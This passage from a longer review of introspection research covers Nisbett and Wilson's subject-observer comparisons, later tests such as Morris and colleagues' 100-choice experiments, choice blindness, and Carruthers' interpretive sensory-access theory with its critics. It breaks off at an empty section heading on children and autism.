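The main evidence that people make these errors by using theories is that outsiders make the same ones. Without that evidence, bad introspection could explain all of the errors. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, yet insist that the other witnesses did not influence them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, these people also said that the presence of others would make no difference to themselves or to anyone else.

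Nisbett and Wilson found the same resemblance in their own studies. Students who read the Updike selection without the two descriptions predicted that both would have increased its impact, which closely matched the reports of students who had read the descriptions. In the word-pair study, outsiders estimated how likely each pair was to bring its target word to mind. Their estimates correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the estimates and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

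Another 75 students predicted how much shock they would take in an experiment. For some, the description included an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage." The assurance did not change their predictions, but most of them said it had, usually by making them willing to take more. Students who had not read it tended to say that it would have affected them the same way.

As with Ana and Ben, mistakes this similar suggest a common method. The participants could have given their answers without any access to the real causes, though the mistakes don't prove that they had none. They might have had some and given the obvious answer because it was easier.

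### The job applicant's file

If people explain themselves with the same theories that outsiders use, both should be accurate when the theories fit and inaccurate when they don't. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking for several kinds of judgment in one experiment.

Female subjects read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counselor at a crisis center. It contained a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview with the director. The experimenters varied five factors independently of one another:

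- whether the file made clear that she was physically attractive
- whether it described superb academic credentials
- whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether it mentioned that she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the subject expected to meet her or some other applicant

Each subject then judged how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant was, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, and how flexible she would be in dealing with them. Afterwards, the experimenters asked how the factors had influenced each judgment. Separate observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would affect how much they liked her. Both groups used 7-point scales running from a great increase to a great decrease.

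Nisbett and Bellows expected accurate reports about intelligence, because people broadly agree on what should count as evidence of it. They expected poor reports on the other three judgments. They had picked some of the factors because earlier research suggested that these have effects few people would guess. For instance, people tend to give better ratings to someone they are about to meet.

To find the true effect of the coffee on liking, the experimenters subtracted the average liking among subjects whose file did not mention the coffee from the average among those whose file did. They did this for each factor and each judgment, and also averaged what subjects and observers said about each factor's influence. They then calculated the correlations between these sets of figures. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and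 a negative number means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Judgment | Subjects' reports and observers' reports | Subjects' reports and true effects | Observers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 | similar to subjects |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 | similar to subjects |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 | .98 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 | similar to subjects |

The first column measures agreement between subjects and observers, which would be high even if both groups were wrong in the same way. The second measures the accuracy of the subjects' reports. The third is the observer baseline, for which Nisbett and Wilson gave a number only for intelligence. On that judgment, the subjects were very accurate, but people who had never seen the file were just as accurate. On the other three, the subjects' reports had little to do with what had actually influenced them,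 and the observers did about as badly. Reading the file and making the judgment gave the subjects no measurable advantage on any of the four judgments. Nisbett and Wilson cited this result to support their rule that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

These figures come from an unpublished 1976 manuscript that Nisbett and Wilson cited before Nisbett and Bellows published the study later in 1977. According to *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (Beauvois and Cambon, 1997), the published article reached the same conclusion. Beauvois and Cambon repeated part of the experiment and found the same pattern among people who were forming an impression of the applicant, but not among people who were trying to memorize the file.

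The correlations are less precise than they look, because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. By the usual statistical standard, a correlation from five pairs must exceed about .88 to count as different from zero. The .84 and .77 in the first column fall short of this individually, although four high correlations out of four are hard to attribute to chance. The low correlations in the second column are less secure, because a correlation of .14 from five pairs is compatible with quite a strong real relationship. The experiment is therefore better evidence that subjects and observers gave the same answers than that the subjects' accuracy was "literally nil," as Nisbett and Wilson put it.

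Averaging also hides differences between subjects, as it did in Bem's simulation. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the subjects like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every subject correctly reported its effect on her. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, so the averages would not reveal the subjects' self-knowledge. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, describes this as a common criticism of the study. Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data person by person and did find some evidence of self-knowledge.

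Other critics objected that each subject saw only one version of the file. Even the experimenters had to compare two groups to learn what effect the coffee had, so it may seem unfair to expect a subject to know it from one reading. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people face the same limit in everyday life, since nobody meets the same teacher twice, once warm and once cold. This is a good defense of the experiment as a model of ordinary explanation. But the limit may also explain the subjects' failure in a way that has little to do with introspection. A subject could be fully aware of everything she thought while reading about the coffee and still not know how she would have rated the applicant without it.

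### When explanations come out right

If people explain themselves with theories, it should be possible to predict when their explanations will be right. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be right when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, a man who has just been punched by a stranger can say accurately why he dislikes the stranger.

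Experiments on verbal conditioning fit this description. The experimenter says "good" or "uh-huh" whenever a subject uses, say, a plural noun, and the subject starts to use more of them. Early researchers thought that subjects were unaware of the influence, but later ones found that subjects could identify it if questioned thoroughly. This did not surprise Nisbett and Wilson, because almost nothing else happened during the experiment, and praise is a very plausible reason for doing something more often. When Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer disguised the arrangement by letting the subject believe that he himself was the experimenter, subjects did not notice the influence even under extensive questioning.

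Explanations should go wrong when the cause is hard to recall or does not look like a cause. Delay makes both problems worse, because people forget what was present and assume it was whatever is usually present. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time. They also expected people to overlook the order in which they saw things, because it seems absurd that order could affect the quality of a nightgown. People also easily overlook surroundings, because a question about an object draws attention to the object. But once somebody mentions the surroundings, they can seem such a plausible cause that people wrongly blame them, as happened with the power saw.

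People also miss the influence of things that don't happen. Someone may sense that a colleague dislikes her because he never smiles or stops to talk, but attribute that impression to a remark of his that had nothing to do with it. Tone of voice and posture are also easy to miss as causes, because people have fewer words for them than for what somebody said. People expect large effects to have large causes, so insomniacs blamed their sleeplessness on stress or neurosis and overlooked irregular hours or smoking before bed.

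Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's account cannot be refuted, because both right and wrong explanations count as evidence for it. The objection would be fair if "plausible" meant "whatever people turned out to report correctly." But the observers' guesses provide a separate measure of plausibility, because an experimenter can collect them before finding out what the subjects say or what really influenced them. If subjects regularly reported real influences that observers thought implausible, that would be evidence against the account.

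### Why it feels like looking inward

People who explain themselves do not usually feel that they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel certain when only a few causes come to mind, and when those causes are noticeable and plausible and have accompanied the same result before. These conditions can hold even when the cause is not the real one, so they predicted that people would be very confident in a conspicuous, plausible cause that had no effect, and less confident in a real one that was hard to notice or seemed unlikely.

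People also know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including their past, their current sensations and what they are paying attention to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that this can make someone's explanation better than an observer's. A man who knows he never noticed the music can rule it out as a reason for leaving a party early. But private knowledge can also mislead him into blaming something that was vivid to him but had no effect, and that an observer would have ignored.

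People can easily mistake this kind of knowledge for knowledge of how their minds work. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. He had noticed a step along the way, but he couldn't say how his uncle's name had come to him.

Experience rarely corrects such mistakes. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life, and may take the insomnia as proof of stress. If he sleeps soundly during an especially stressful week, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him.

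## Tests of whether people beat informed observers

Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of subjects with observers was unfair to the subjects. Over the next few years, some of them repeated it with designs that gave subjects a better chance to show what they knew.

### Objections to the first experiments

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that the theory could not be refuted and complained that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the contents of their minds, such as what they are thinking about. So a defender of the theory can call a step in a subject's thinking content if she describes it correctly, and process if she gets it wrong. Peter White added, according to MacCoun, that any process breaks down into smaller ones, which leaves no natural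 place to draw the line between content and process. Nisbett and Ross later rephrased the question as whether a person knows that a particular response depends on a particular stimulus, which experimenters can test.

Smith and Miller also objected to the averaging in Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant. To see how much averaging can hide, suppose Carla and Dev each rate many applicants, so that an experimenter can measure how many points each fact adds to or subtracts from their liking for an applicant.

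| Fact about the applicant | Carla, true effect | Carla, report | Dev, true effect | Dev, report | Average true effect | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled coffee | +4 | +3 | −3 | −4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car accident | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong credentials | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Carla finds clumsiness endearing, Dev can't stand it, and both know this about themselves. Each person's reports correlate .96 with the true effects. Both make the same small mistake, rating the spilled coffee a point too harshly and the credentials a point too kindly, as most people would expect them to. When the experimenter averages their figures, their opposite tastes nearly cancel and the shared mistake dominates, so the average reports correlate −1 with the average effects. An observer who guessed that coffee hurts a little and credentials help a little would match the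 average report perfectly, so Carla and Dev would seem to know nothing beyond the usual theory.

Nobody can calculate individual effects like these from Nisbett and Bellows's data, because each of their subjects read only one version of the file. Smith and Miller instead checked whether subjects who said a fact had influenced them also gave higher ratings than average. They did, though MacCoun describes the correlations as small. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence of access to mental processes, which seems too strong. A subject who had just given the applicant a high rating could have inferred that the coffee had helped, or at least done no harm. An observer who knew the subject's rating could have inferred the same, but Nisbett and Bellows did not tell their observers how anyone had rated the applicant.

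Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what the experimenter expects, could explain why subjects' and observers' answers match. Researchers who worry about such cues sometimes describe an experiment to outsiders and ask how they would respond. If the outsiders' answers match the real subjects' behavior, the subjects may only have been responding to the cues. Nisbett and Wilson had taken the same kind of match as a sign of shared theories, but subjects and outsiders could also have responded to the same cues in the questions. Adair and Spinner concluded that comparing subjects' answers with observers' is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own thinking.

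This objection leaves open whether the subjects did not know what had influenced them or knew but did not say, though their reports are no more accurate either way. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon suspected in 1980 that the questions were at fault. Someone asked why he supposes he took more shock than average can answer by guessing, which may be easier than trying to remember what he was thinking. They recommended asking people to think aloud during a task, while the relevant information is still in short-term memory.

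### Many judgments from the same person

The obvious way to avoid averaging across subjects was to have each person make many judgments. In White's 1980 experiment, subjects read several facts about each of 32 fictitious people and rated how much they would like them. Some reported the influence of the facts right after each judgment, and others a week after the task. Those who waited would still have had their tastes and theories, but had presumably forgotten most of what they had thought during the task. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the traits, and the difference disappeared when White averaged across subjects as Nisbett and Bellows had done.

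White presented this as a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson and of Bem. But Sprangers and colleagues reanalyzed his data in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) and found no evidence that memory of the process had made reports more accurate. Their own experiment, with 51 undergraduates, did not support his claim either.

Peter Wright and Peter Rip (1981) used observers who had lived with the subjects for years. They had 140 high school juniors and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges that differed in five respects. Each family member then rated how desirable the various features had been in their own ranking, and estimated the ratings of the other two. MacCoun reports that the self-reports accounted for 40 percent more variance than the relatives' estimates.

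In a second experiment, Wright and Rip got some people to rely on features that others tended to ignore. These people described their own judgments less accurately than people who had relied on conventional features, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. But subjects whose instructions stressed accurate recall still did better than observers. The two experiments suggest that people use common theories to explain their judgments but also know something about those judgments that observers don't.

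Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis (1982) tried to measure how much people's reports add to what observers can predict. They warned their subjects in advance that they would have to report what had influenced their judgments. The correlation between reported and actual influence was .42, but it fell to .15 after Kraut and Lewis statistically removed whatever observers could have predicted without seeing the judgments. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation before the adjustment and about 2 percent after it. Subjects could have gained even that 2 percent by noticing patterns in their own ratings, which the observers had not seen.

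MacCoun's own experiment closed this gap. His 146 students read 32 descriptions of people who differed in gender, intelligence, attractiveness, extraversion and politics. They rated how much they would like each person, and afterwards reported how much each trait had affected their ratings. MacCoun paired some students with observers, who read the same descriptions in the same order while listening to a recording of the student announcing each rating. For each participant, he calculated the correlation between the reported and actual influence of the five traits. The correlation averaged .37 for students who reported immediately, .33 for students who reported a week later and .34 for the observers.

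These differences were not statistically reliable. But a correlation over only five traits is noisy, and the scatter in MacCoun's scores implies a margin of error of about .18 on the comparison between students and observers. His result is therefore compatible with no advantage for the students or a fairly large one.

Some students thought aloud during the task, and MacCoun asked others to pay careful attention to how they reached their judgments. The students asked to pay attention scored .13 higher than those with no special instructions, although this difference was not reliable either. The observers paired with these attentive students also tended to do better. Perhaps these students judged more consistently, which would make their judgments easier for anyone to describe.

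People did no better than strangers at explaining their moods. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other things that might affect it. They then estimated how much each factor had mattered. Their estimates differed greatly from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the diaries, but were almost the same as observers' estimates. However, the women had to say what caused their moods, while the diaries could only show what correlated with them. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, corrected this by asking which factors predicted mood, and got a similar result.

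The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* reports that Wilson's participants made several errors but were not clueless. When a separate group of students was asked how sleep, weather and the other factors relate to mood on average, their answers mirrored the participants'. Wilson concluded that people have privileged information about why they act as they do, but that on balance it gives them little advantage over strangers.

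Mood may be an unusually hard case. MacCoun points out that two months is a long time to remember. People also don't choose their moods. A bad night's sleep can make someone irritable without her thinking about sleep, so there may be nothing for her to introspect. To learn that sleep affects her mood, she would have to notice a pattern across many days, and the Chapmans' experiments suggest that people are bad at that.

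By the end of the 1980s, this line of research had stalled. In 1988, ten years after the debate began, White reviewed the research and found mostly inconclusive results. In an earlier article, he had given up on the original proposal as untestable, because nobody could determine how much introspection contributed to a report, and the report's accuracy alone would not show it. He expected further refinements of the tests to be "an empty methodological exercise."

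Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, agreed that the comparison with observers had failed, so they used a different method. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and on some trials secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 27.5 percent of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, in words that differed very little from those they used to explain real choices.

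### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues again compared people with observers, on a much larger scale. They recruited samples of Americans online to match the national population in age, race and gender. After exclusions, 723 people made choices and reported on them, and 421 others served as observers.

Two groups of deciders chose between hypothetical homes to rent. A third group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Each decider made 100 choices. For each choice, a table described the two options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not mention that they would have to report on it.

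To find out how someone actually chose, Morris and colleagues fitted statistical models to that person's choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

The probability of choosing home A over home B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value. A person might give size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else nothing. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.715. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.575. If β is 10, this person chooses A about 80 percent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the person's 100 choices most probable.

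People often simplify such choices. They may use only one attribute, count several attributes equally, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts lead to different choices, so researchers can tell them apart. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would value A at 1.1 and B at 1.5, and would usually take B. Combining the shortcuts where possible gives five methods besides the standard model. When Morris and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated decision-makers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 percent of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

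Only 40 percent of the real deciders used the standard model. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they sometimes checked an accurate report against a wrong account of how the person had chosen.

After choosing, deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted weights. The correlation averaged .80 and .86 in the two groups that chose homes, and .57 in the group that chose films.

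About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films. For the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the correlations were .71, .80 and .42, so the high figures do not come merely from people knowing which attributes they had ignored.

Deciders were less accurate at naming their method. Between 35 and 47 percent reported all three shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

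Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists, most of them academics, to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of .44 for the weights, and senior faculty predicted .32. Only three predicted .80, the highest prediction. They predicted almost exactly how many people would name their method correctly, so their pessimism was specific to the weights, the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson had said people could not report.

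### The paid observers

Each observer followed one decider through the task. The observer saw the same two options, waited the same seven seconds, learned which one the decider had picked, and then clicked on that option. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider and earned a bonus for accuracy. The design follows Nisbett and Wilson's proposal and a 1987 study by Igor Gavanski and Curt Hoffman. Gavanski and Hoffman had asked whether people learn what influences their judgments by attending to the process of judging or by noticing which factors their judgments vary with.

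| | Deciders' average correlation | Observers' average correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | .80 | about .63 | .17 |
| Films | .57 | about .32 | .25 |

The deciders' reports explained more of the variation in the fitted weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. Both differences are close to the smallest that MacCoun's experiment could have detected. Deciders were also 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to name the right method, though this result was barely statistically significant.

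The observers scored .63, which means that a stranger who has watched someone choose between homes can describe that person's priorities quite well, and better than the experts expected people to describe their own. A decider could have reached the same level without any introspection.

The observers also failed to use all the information they had. Morris and colleagues calculated the weights from the options and the choices alone, and the observers had seen both. The experiment therefore does not show that deciders had information beyond those options and choices. It does make it unlikely that deciders worked out their weights just by looking back over their choices, because the observers, who tried this for money, did worse.

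Deciders could still have relied on private theories about themselves. Morris and colleagues reasoned that observers who resembled their decider in age, gender and similar traits would share more of these theories and so describe the decider better. Resemblance explained only 1 percent of the variation in observers' accuracy. Deciders with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate than the others, although they should have had better theories.

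This evidence counts against private theories that come from belonging to a group, but it has less bearing on theories that come from one person's history, because another woman of Ana's age and background might not share her hatred of commuting. A more direct check would have been to ask deciders for their weights before the first choice, as Nisbett and Wilson had suggested for the stockbroker, but Morris and colleagues did not do this.

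A decider may also have settled on a rule early, such as avoiding traffic at all costs, and known how she chose because she remembered the rule. This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the gap was larger for films, where only 15 percent of deciders used a single attribute. Deciders might also have heard themselves think "too noisy" before clicking, and philosophers disagree about whether learning from inner speech counts as introspection.

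### Why the results differ from those of 1977

Morris and colleagues changed the test in several ways that favored self-knowledge. They checked each person's report against that person's own weights, so people with unusual tastes could get credit for knowing them. Their deciders also saw each attribute take many values over 100 choices, whereas each of Nisbett and Bellows's subjects read a single file.

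The most important difference is probably that deciders were shown the possible causes. They chose by reading a table that named all nine attributes, and the questions afterwards listed the same nine, so nobody had to discover that the kitchen was a possible influence. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the real cause was often something people had no reason to consider, such as a list of word pairs they had memorized for another task. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to report influences when nobody spells out the attributes. Johansson's participants saw faces without a table of attributes, and they readily gave reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen.

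The instruction to pay attention may also have helped. Morris suggests that people miss many of their own mental steps because they do not attend to them, and could notice them if they did. He compares this to a famous experiment in which people busy with another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though the gorilla is easy to see for anyone who looks. But Morris and colleagues gave the instruction to every decider, so their experiment cannot show whether it made a difference. The only direct comparison here is MacCoun's, and his result was uncertain.

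People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained this variation, including how insightful people believed themselves to be, so feeling sure of knowing your own mind doesn't make your account of your choices more credible. Some of the variation must be noise, since each correlation rests on only nine attributes.

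*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports a similar advantage for motives. In five experiments with 2,191 people, participants said how much they wanted various outcomes, and the experimenters compared these reports with the preferences revealed by participants' choices. The reports were more accurate than observers' inferences. They also stayed accurate after the experimenters shifted people's preferences, which would not be expected if people relied on a fixed theory about themselves. People whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. Still, the reports in these experiments were about mental states, which Nisbett and Wilson agreed people can know.

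### Influences that nobody listed

Neither set of experiments tested the kind of influence that made Nisbett and Wilson's paper famous, such as the position of the stockings. Morris and colleagues randomized which home appeared on which side and the order of the attributes, and excluded anyone who picked the same side on more than 80 percent of trials. These precautions are sensible for measuring weights, but if most deciders slightly favored the home on the right, that bias would have counted as noise in the model, and no later question would have let them report or deny it.

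A person could therefore describe her weights accurately and still be wrong about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking experiment was never a test of introspection. On this view, introspection concerns the process of deciding, and researchers have wrongly treated position as part of that process when it is a cause acting on it. A shopper may know that she compared the knit and then settled on the last pair. This defense of introspection is reasonable, but it gives up much of what people claim when they explain themselves. Shoppers who said that position had not affected them were making a claim about causes, and they were probably wrong.

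Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of influence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways that are hard to predict. An experimenter could show such cues to some participants and then ask them what had changed about how they chose. If they described the change correctly, it would be hard to explain their accuracy by a theory, whether shared or private.

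## Turning mind-reading on oneself: Carruthers' interpretive sensory-access theory

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe what causes their decisions, but they did not doubt that people know what they have decided. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that people know even this directly. In *How we know our own minds* (2009) and the book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have to interpret themselves to find out what they believe, intend or have just decided. He calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory.

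### One faculty for every mind

People use what others do and say to work out what they believe, want and feel. Psychologists call this mind-reading. Carruthers thinks that people have a single faculty for mind-reading and learn about their own attitudes by turning it on themselves.

His argument depends on what information reaches the mind-reading faculty. To interpret a smile or a spoken phrase, the faculty must receive what the person sees and hears. Carruthers relies on a common account of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts whatever a person is attending to, so that memory, reasoning, speech and other systems can all use it at once. Mental images and inner speech (silently talking to oneself) use the same sensory systems as seeing and hearing, so the brain can broadcast them too. But judgments, decisions and intentions have no sensory form, so on Carruthers' view they affect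 what a person does without ever becoming available to the mind-reading faculty.

Someone looking at a tomato therefore doesn't need to interpret herself to know that she is seeing one, because the sight reaches the mind-reading faculty directly. Carruthers says the same of mental images and of momentary feelings such as liking or wanting something. Alex Byrne, who reviewed *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that this makes the title misleading, since Carruthers thinks a large part of the mind isn't opaque.

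### "I decided to go to the bank"

Suppose a woman at work remembers that she has a check to deposit and decides to go to the bank at lunchtime. On Carruthers' account, the decision is unconscious. It leads her to say to herself "I'll go to the bank," and perhaps to picture the line at the counter. Her brain broadcasts the sentence and the picture.

She then understands the sentence much as she would if a colleague had said it. She has to recognize the words and take "bank" to mean a financial bank, not a riverbank. She also has to work out what attitude the sentence expresses, because "I'll go to the bank" could be a decision, a prediction or a line from a song. She has a check in her bag and lunchtime is approaching, so the obvious reading is a decision, and she concludes that she has decided to go to the bank. If asked how she knows, she will probably say that she just does.

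One might object that saying the sentence to herself was the decision, so there was nothing left to interpret. Carruthers answers that a real decision settles what a person will do without any further thinking. The silent sentence gets her to the bank only if she takes it as a commitment and also wants to keep her commitments, so whatever finally settles the matter is still hidden from her. This seems too strict. People often say they decided to do something but didn't do it, so what they ordinarily call a decision may be no firmer than the silent sentence. If so, she knows at least some of her decisions without inferring a hidden event behind them. In a related dispute, Carruthers argues in *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013) against philosophers who think that having a belief and knowing that one has it are not separate things.

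### Why it doesn't feel like interpretation

The woman doesn't feel that she is interpreting anything, but neither does someone listening to a friend. The listener hears what the friend means, and usually notices an ambiguous word only after misunderstanding it. The woman's own sentence is even easier to understand, because she was already thinking about money when she produced it.

Carruthers also thinks that when people read minds, they assume that anyone who thinks she has decided something really has. The assumption saves effort and rarely leads to a wrong answer, so evolution could have favored it even if it is false. He predicts that people in every culture will share it. Later experiments suggest that people overestimate how much access they have to their own minds, but don't expect that access to be complete.

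Byrne objects in a review that this explains the wrong belief. Carruthers may have explained why people think their judgments about their own minds can hardly be mistaken. But most people have never considered whether they reach those judgments by interpretation, so they have no intuition about it for him to explain away. This seems right, and it means the ordinary feeling of "just knowing" is not much evidence for either side.

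Carruthers' view resembles several older ones. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others, and he counted silent speech as part of the evidence. But Ryle did not explain how people know that they have an itch, while Carruthers explicitly makes an exception for sensations. In Bem's self-perception theory, people interpret themselves mainly from their outward behavior, and only when their internal cues are weak. Carruthers thinks that people interpret themselves even when those cues are strong, using inner speech and mental images that bystanders cannot observe.

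The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 1993, largely from experiments with children, that people know their own attitudes by applying a theory of how minds work. Three-year-olds who open a candy box and find pencils often say they had expected pencils. They also expect another child, who hasn't looked inside, to guess pencils. Gopnik thinks children develop their theory as scientists do, by revising it when it fails. Carruthers thinks mind-reading is largely innate, and he draws his evidence more from the mistakes adults make.

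### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

If people learn what they have decided by interpreting cues, misleading cues should make them wrong about their decisions without their noticing. The best-known experiment of this kind is the photograph swap, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues first tried on 120 people in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They named the effect choice blindness.

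Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On three trials, he used a hidden card to hand over the other photograph instead, covering the chosen one with his sleeve. The person picked up the photograph and immediately explained the choice.

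The experimenters made 354 swaps, not counting those for two people who saw how the trick worked. People noticed 46 of them (13 percent) at the time. In interviews afterwards, people who had suspected something could pick out the swapped photographs, and the experimenters gave them credit even if they also picked out genuine ones. This raised the total to 26 percent at most. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Of the people who missed every swap, 84 percent thought they would notice if someone played such a trick on them.

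Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some people had clearly made up their reasons, since they praised a feature, such as dark hair, that only the face in their hand had. A few gave a reason that fit only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. In their follow-up, Johansson and colleagues encouraged some people to talk for up to a minute, in case longer explanations would differ more clearly. These explanations averaged 97 words instead of 20, but the extra length hardly helped to tell real choices from swapped ones.

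Carruthers can explain this easily. When a person is holding a photograph and an experimenter asks why she chose it, she has excellent evidence that she did choose it. She looks for something attractive in the face and gives that as her reason. If she had direct access to her decision, we would expect her to notice often that the photograph conflicted with it.

But she explains her decision a few seconds after making it, so someone who believes in introspection can say that she knew it at the time and then forgot it. Choice blindness would then be a failure of memory. She may also have come to like the second face once she believed she had chosen it, in which case she is wrong about her earlier choice but right about her present attitude. The people who praised the missing smile had evidently kept some trace of the original choice. The experiment also didn't test whether outsiders who saw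 only the second photograph would guess the same reasons. If they did, the case for interpretation would be stronger.

People can also do much better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had an expert guide people through describing some of their choices. For those choices, people detected 80 percent of the swaps. The paper concludes that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through particular mental acts. Carruthers could reply that the guidance helped people remember what the first face looked like, and he agrees that they can recall images without interpretation. Gabriel Vogel's thesis at Lund describes the mechanisms behind choice blindness as very little understood, so the experiment can't yet settle which explanation is right.

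### From some mistakes to every case

Carruthers' opponents accept that people sometimes confabulate, but deny that this shows people always interpret themselves. A person may introspect most of the time and fall back on interpretation when introspection fails.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich developed a detailed version of this view in 2003. They propose that the mind contains a monitoring mechanism, which takes a belief such as "It is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining." The mechanism could be very simple, since it only has to copy the content and add "I believe that." People would need their ordinary theory of minds for other tasks, such as explaining what caused a belief. Nichols and Stich can therefore accept nearly everything Nisbett and Wilson found. The shoppers who praised the last pair of stockings were wrong about why they preferred it but right about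 which pair they preferred.

Alvin Goldman also believes in introspection, but gives it a larger role. He thinks people recognize their own mental states somewhat as they recognize a color, and understand others by simulation. To predict what a friend will do about a lost credit card, you would imagine being in the friend's place and attribute your imagined decision to them. You would have to recognize that decision first, so if Goldman is right, self-knowledge can't be mind-reading turned inward.

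Carruthers replies that people who confabulate don't notice that they are doing so. Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Conscious Attitudes*, sets out this argument, citing experiments in which people's posture or head-nodding affected the attitudes they ascribed to themselves. If interpretation and introspection feel the same, the feeling of knowing directly can't show that people ever introspect. Everyone agrees that people have a mind-reading faculty, so those who also posit introspection need other evidence for it. Carruthers also argues that his theory predicts that people will go wrong when the cues are misleading, while his opponents can only say afterwards that introspection must have failed.

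The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is unfair to Nichols and Stich, who do predict that people will be worse at explaining their attitudes than at reporting them. To refute them, Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about a current attitude. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, a largely favorable review of the theory's first ten years, concedes that Carruthers relied heavily on two weak experiments for such cases. In one, by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, people moved a cursor jointly with a confederate. When the confederate forced a stop on an object whose name they had just heard, they tended to feel that they had intended the stop. In the other, magnetic brain stimulation supposedly biased which hand people moved while they felt that they were choosing freely.

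Rimkevičius cites better studies from 2015 and 2016, in which people denied making decisions they had in fact made. But the experimenters used hypnosis or elaborate deception, and introspection could fail under those conditions and still work well in ordinary life.

Other critics explain confabulation by the social situation. Georges Rey suggests that people make up reasons because they feel conversational pressure to answer. Sophie Keeling proposes that they do it because they want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. Rimkevičius replies that experimenters usually try hard to remove such pressure, and that people also misidentify causes that nobody would expect them to justify. He adds that Keeling's proposal is compatible with Carruthers' theory, since a wish to give good reasons could influence how people interpret themselves.

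### Children, autism and a patient's two hands

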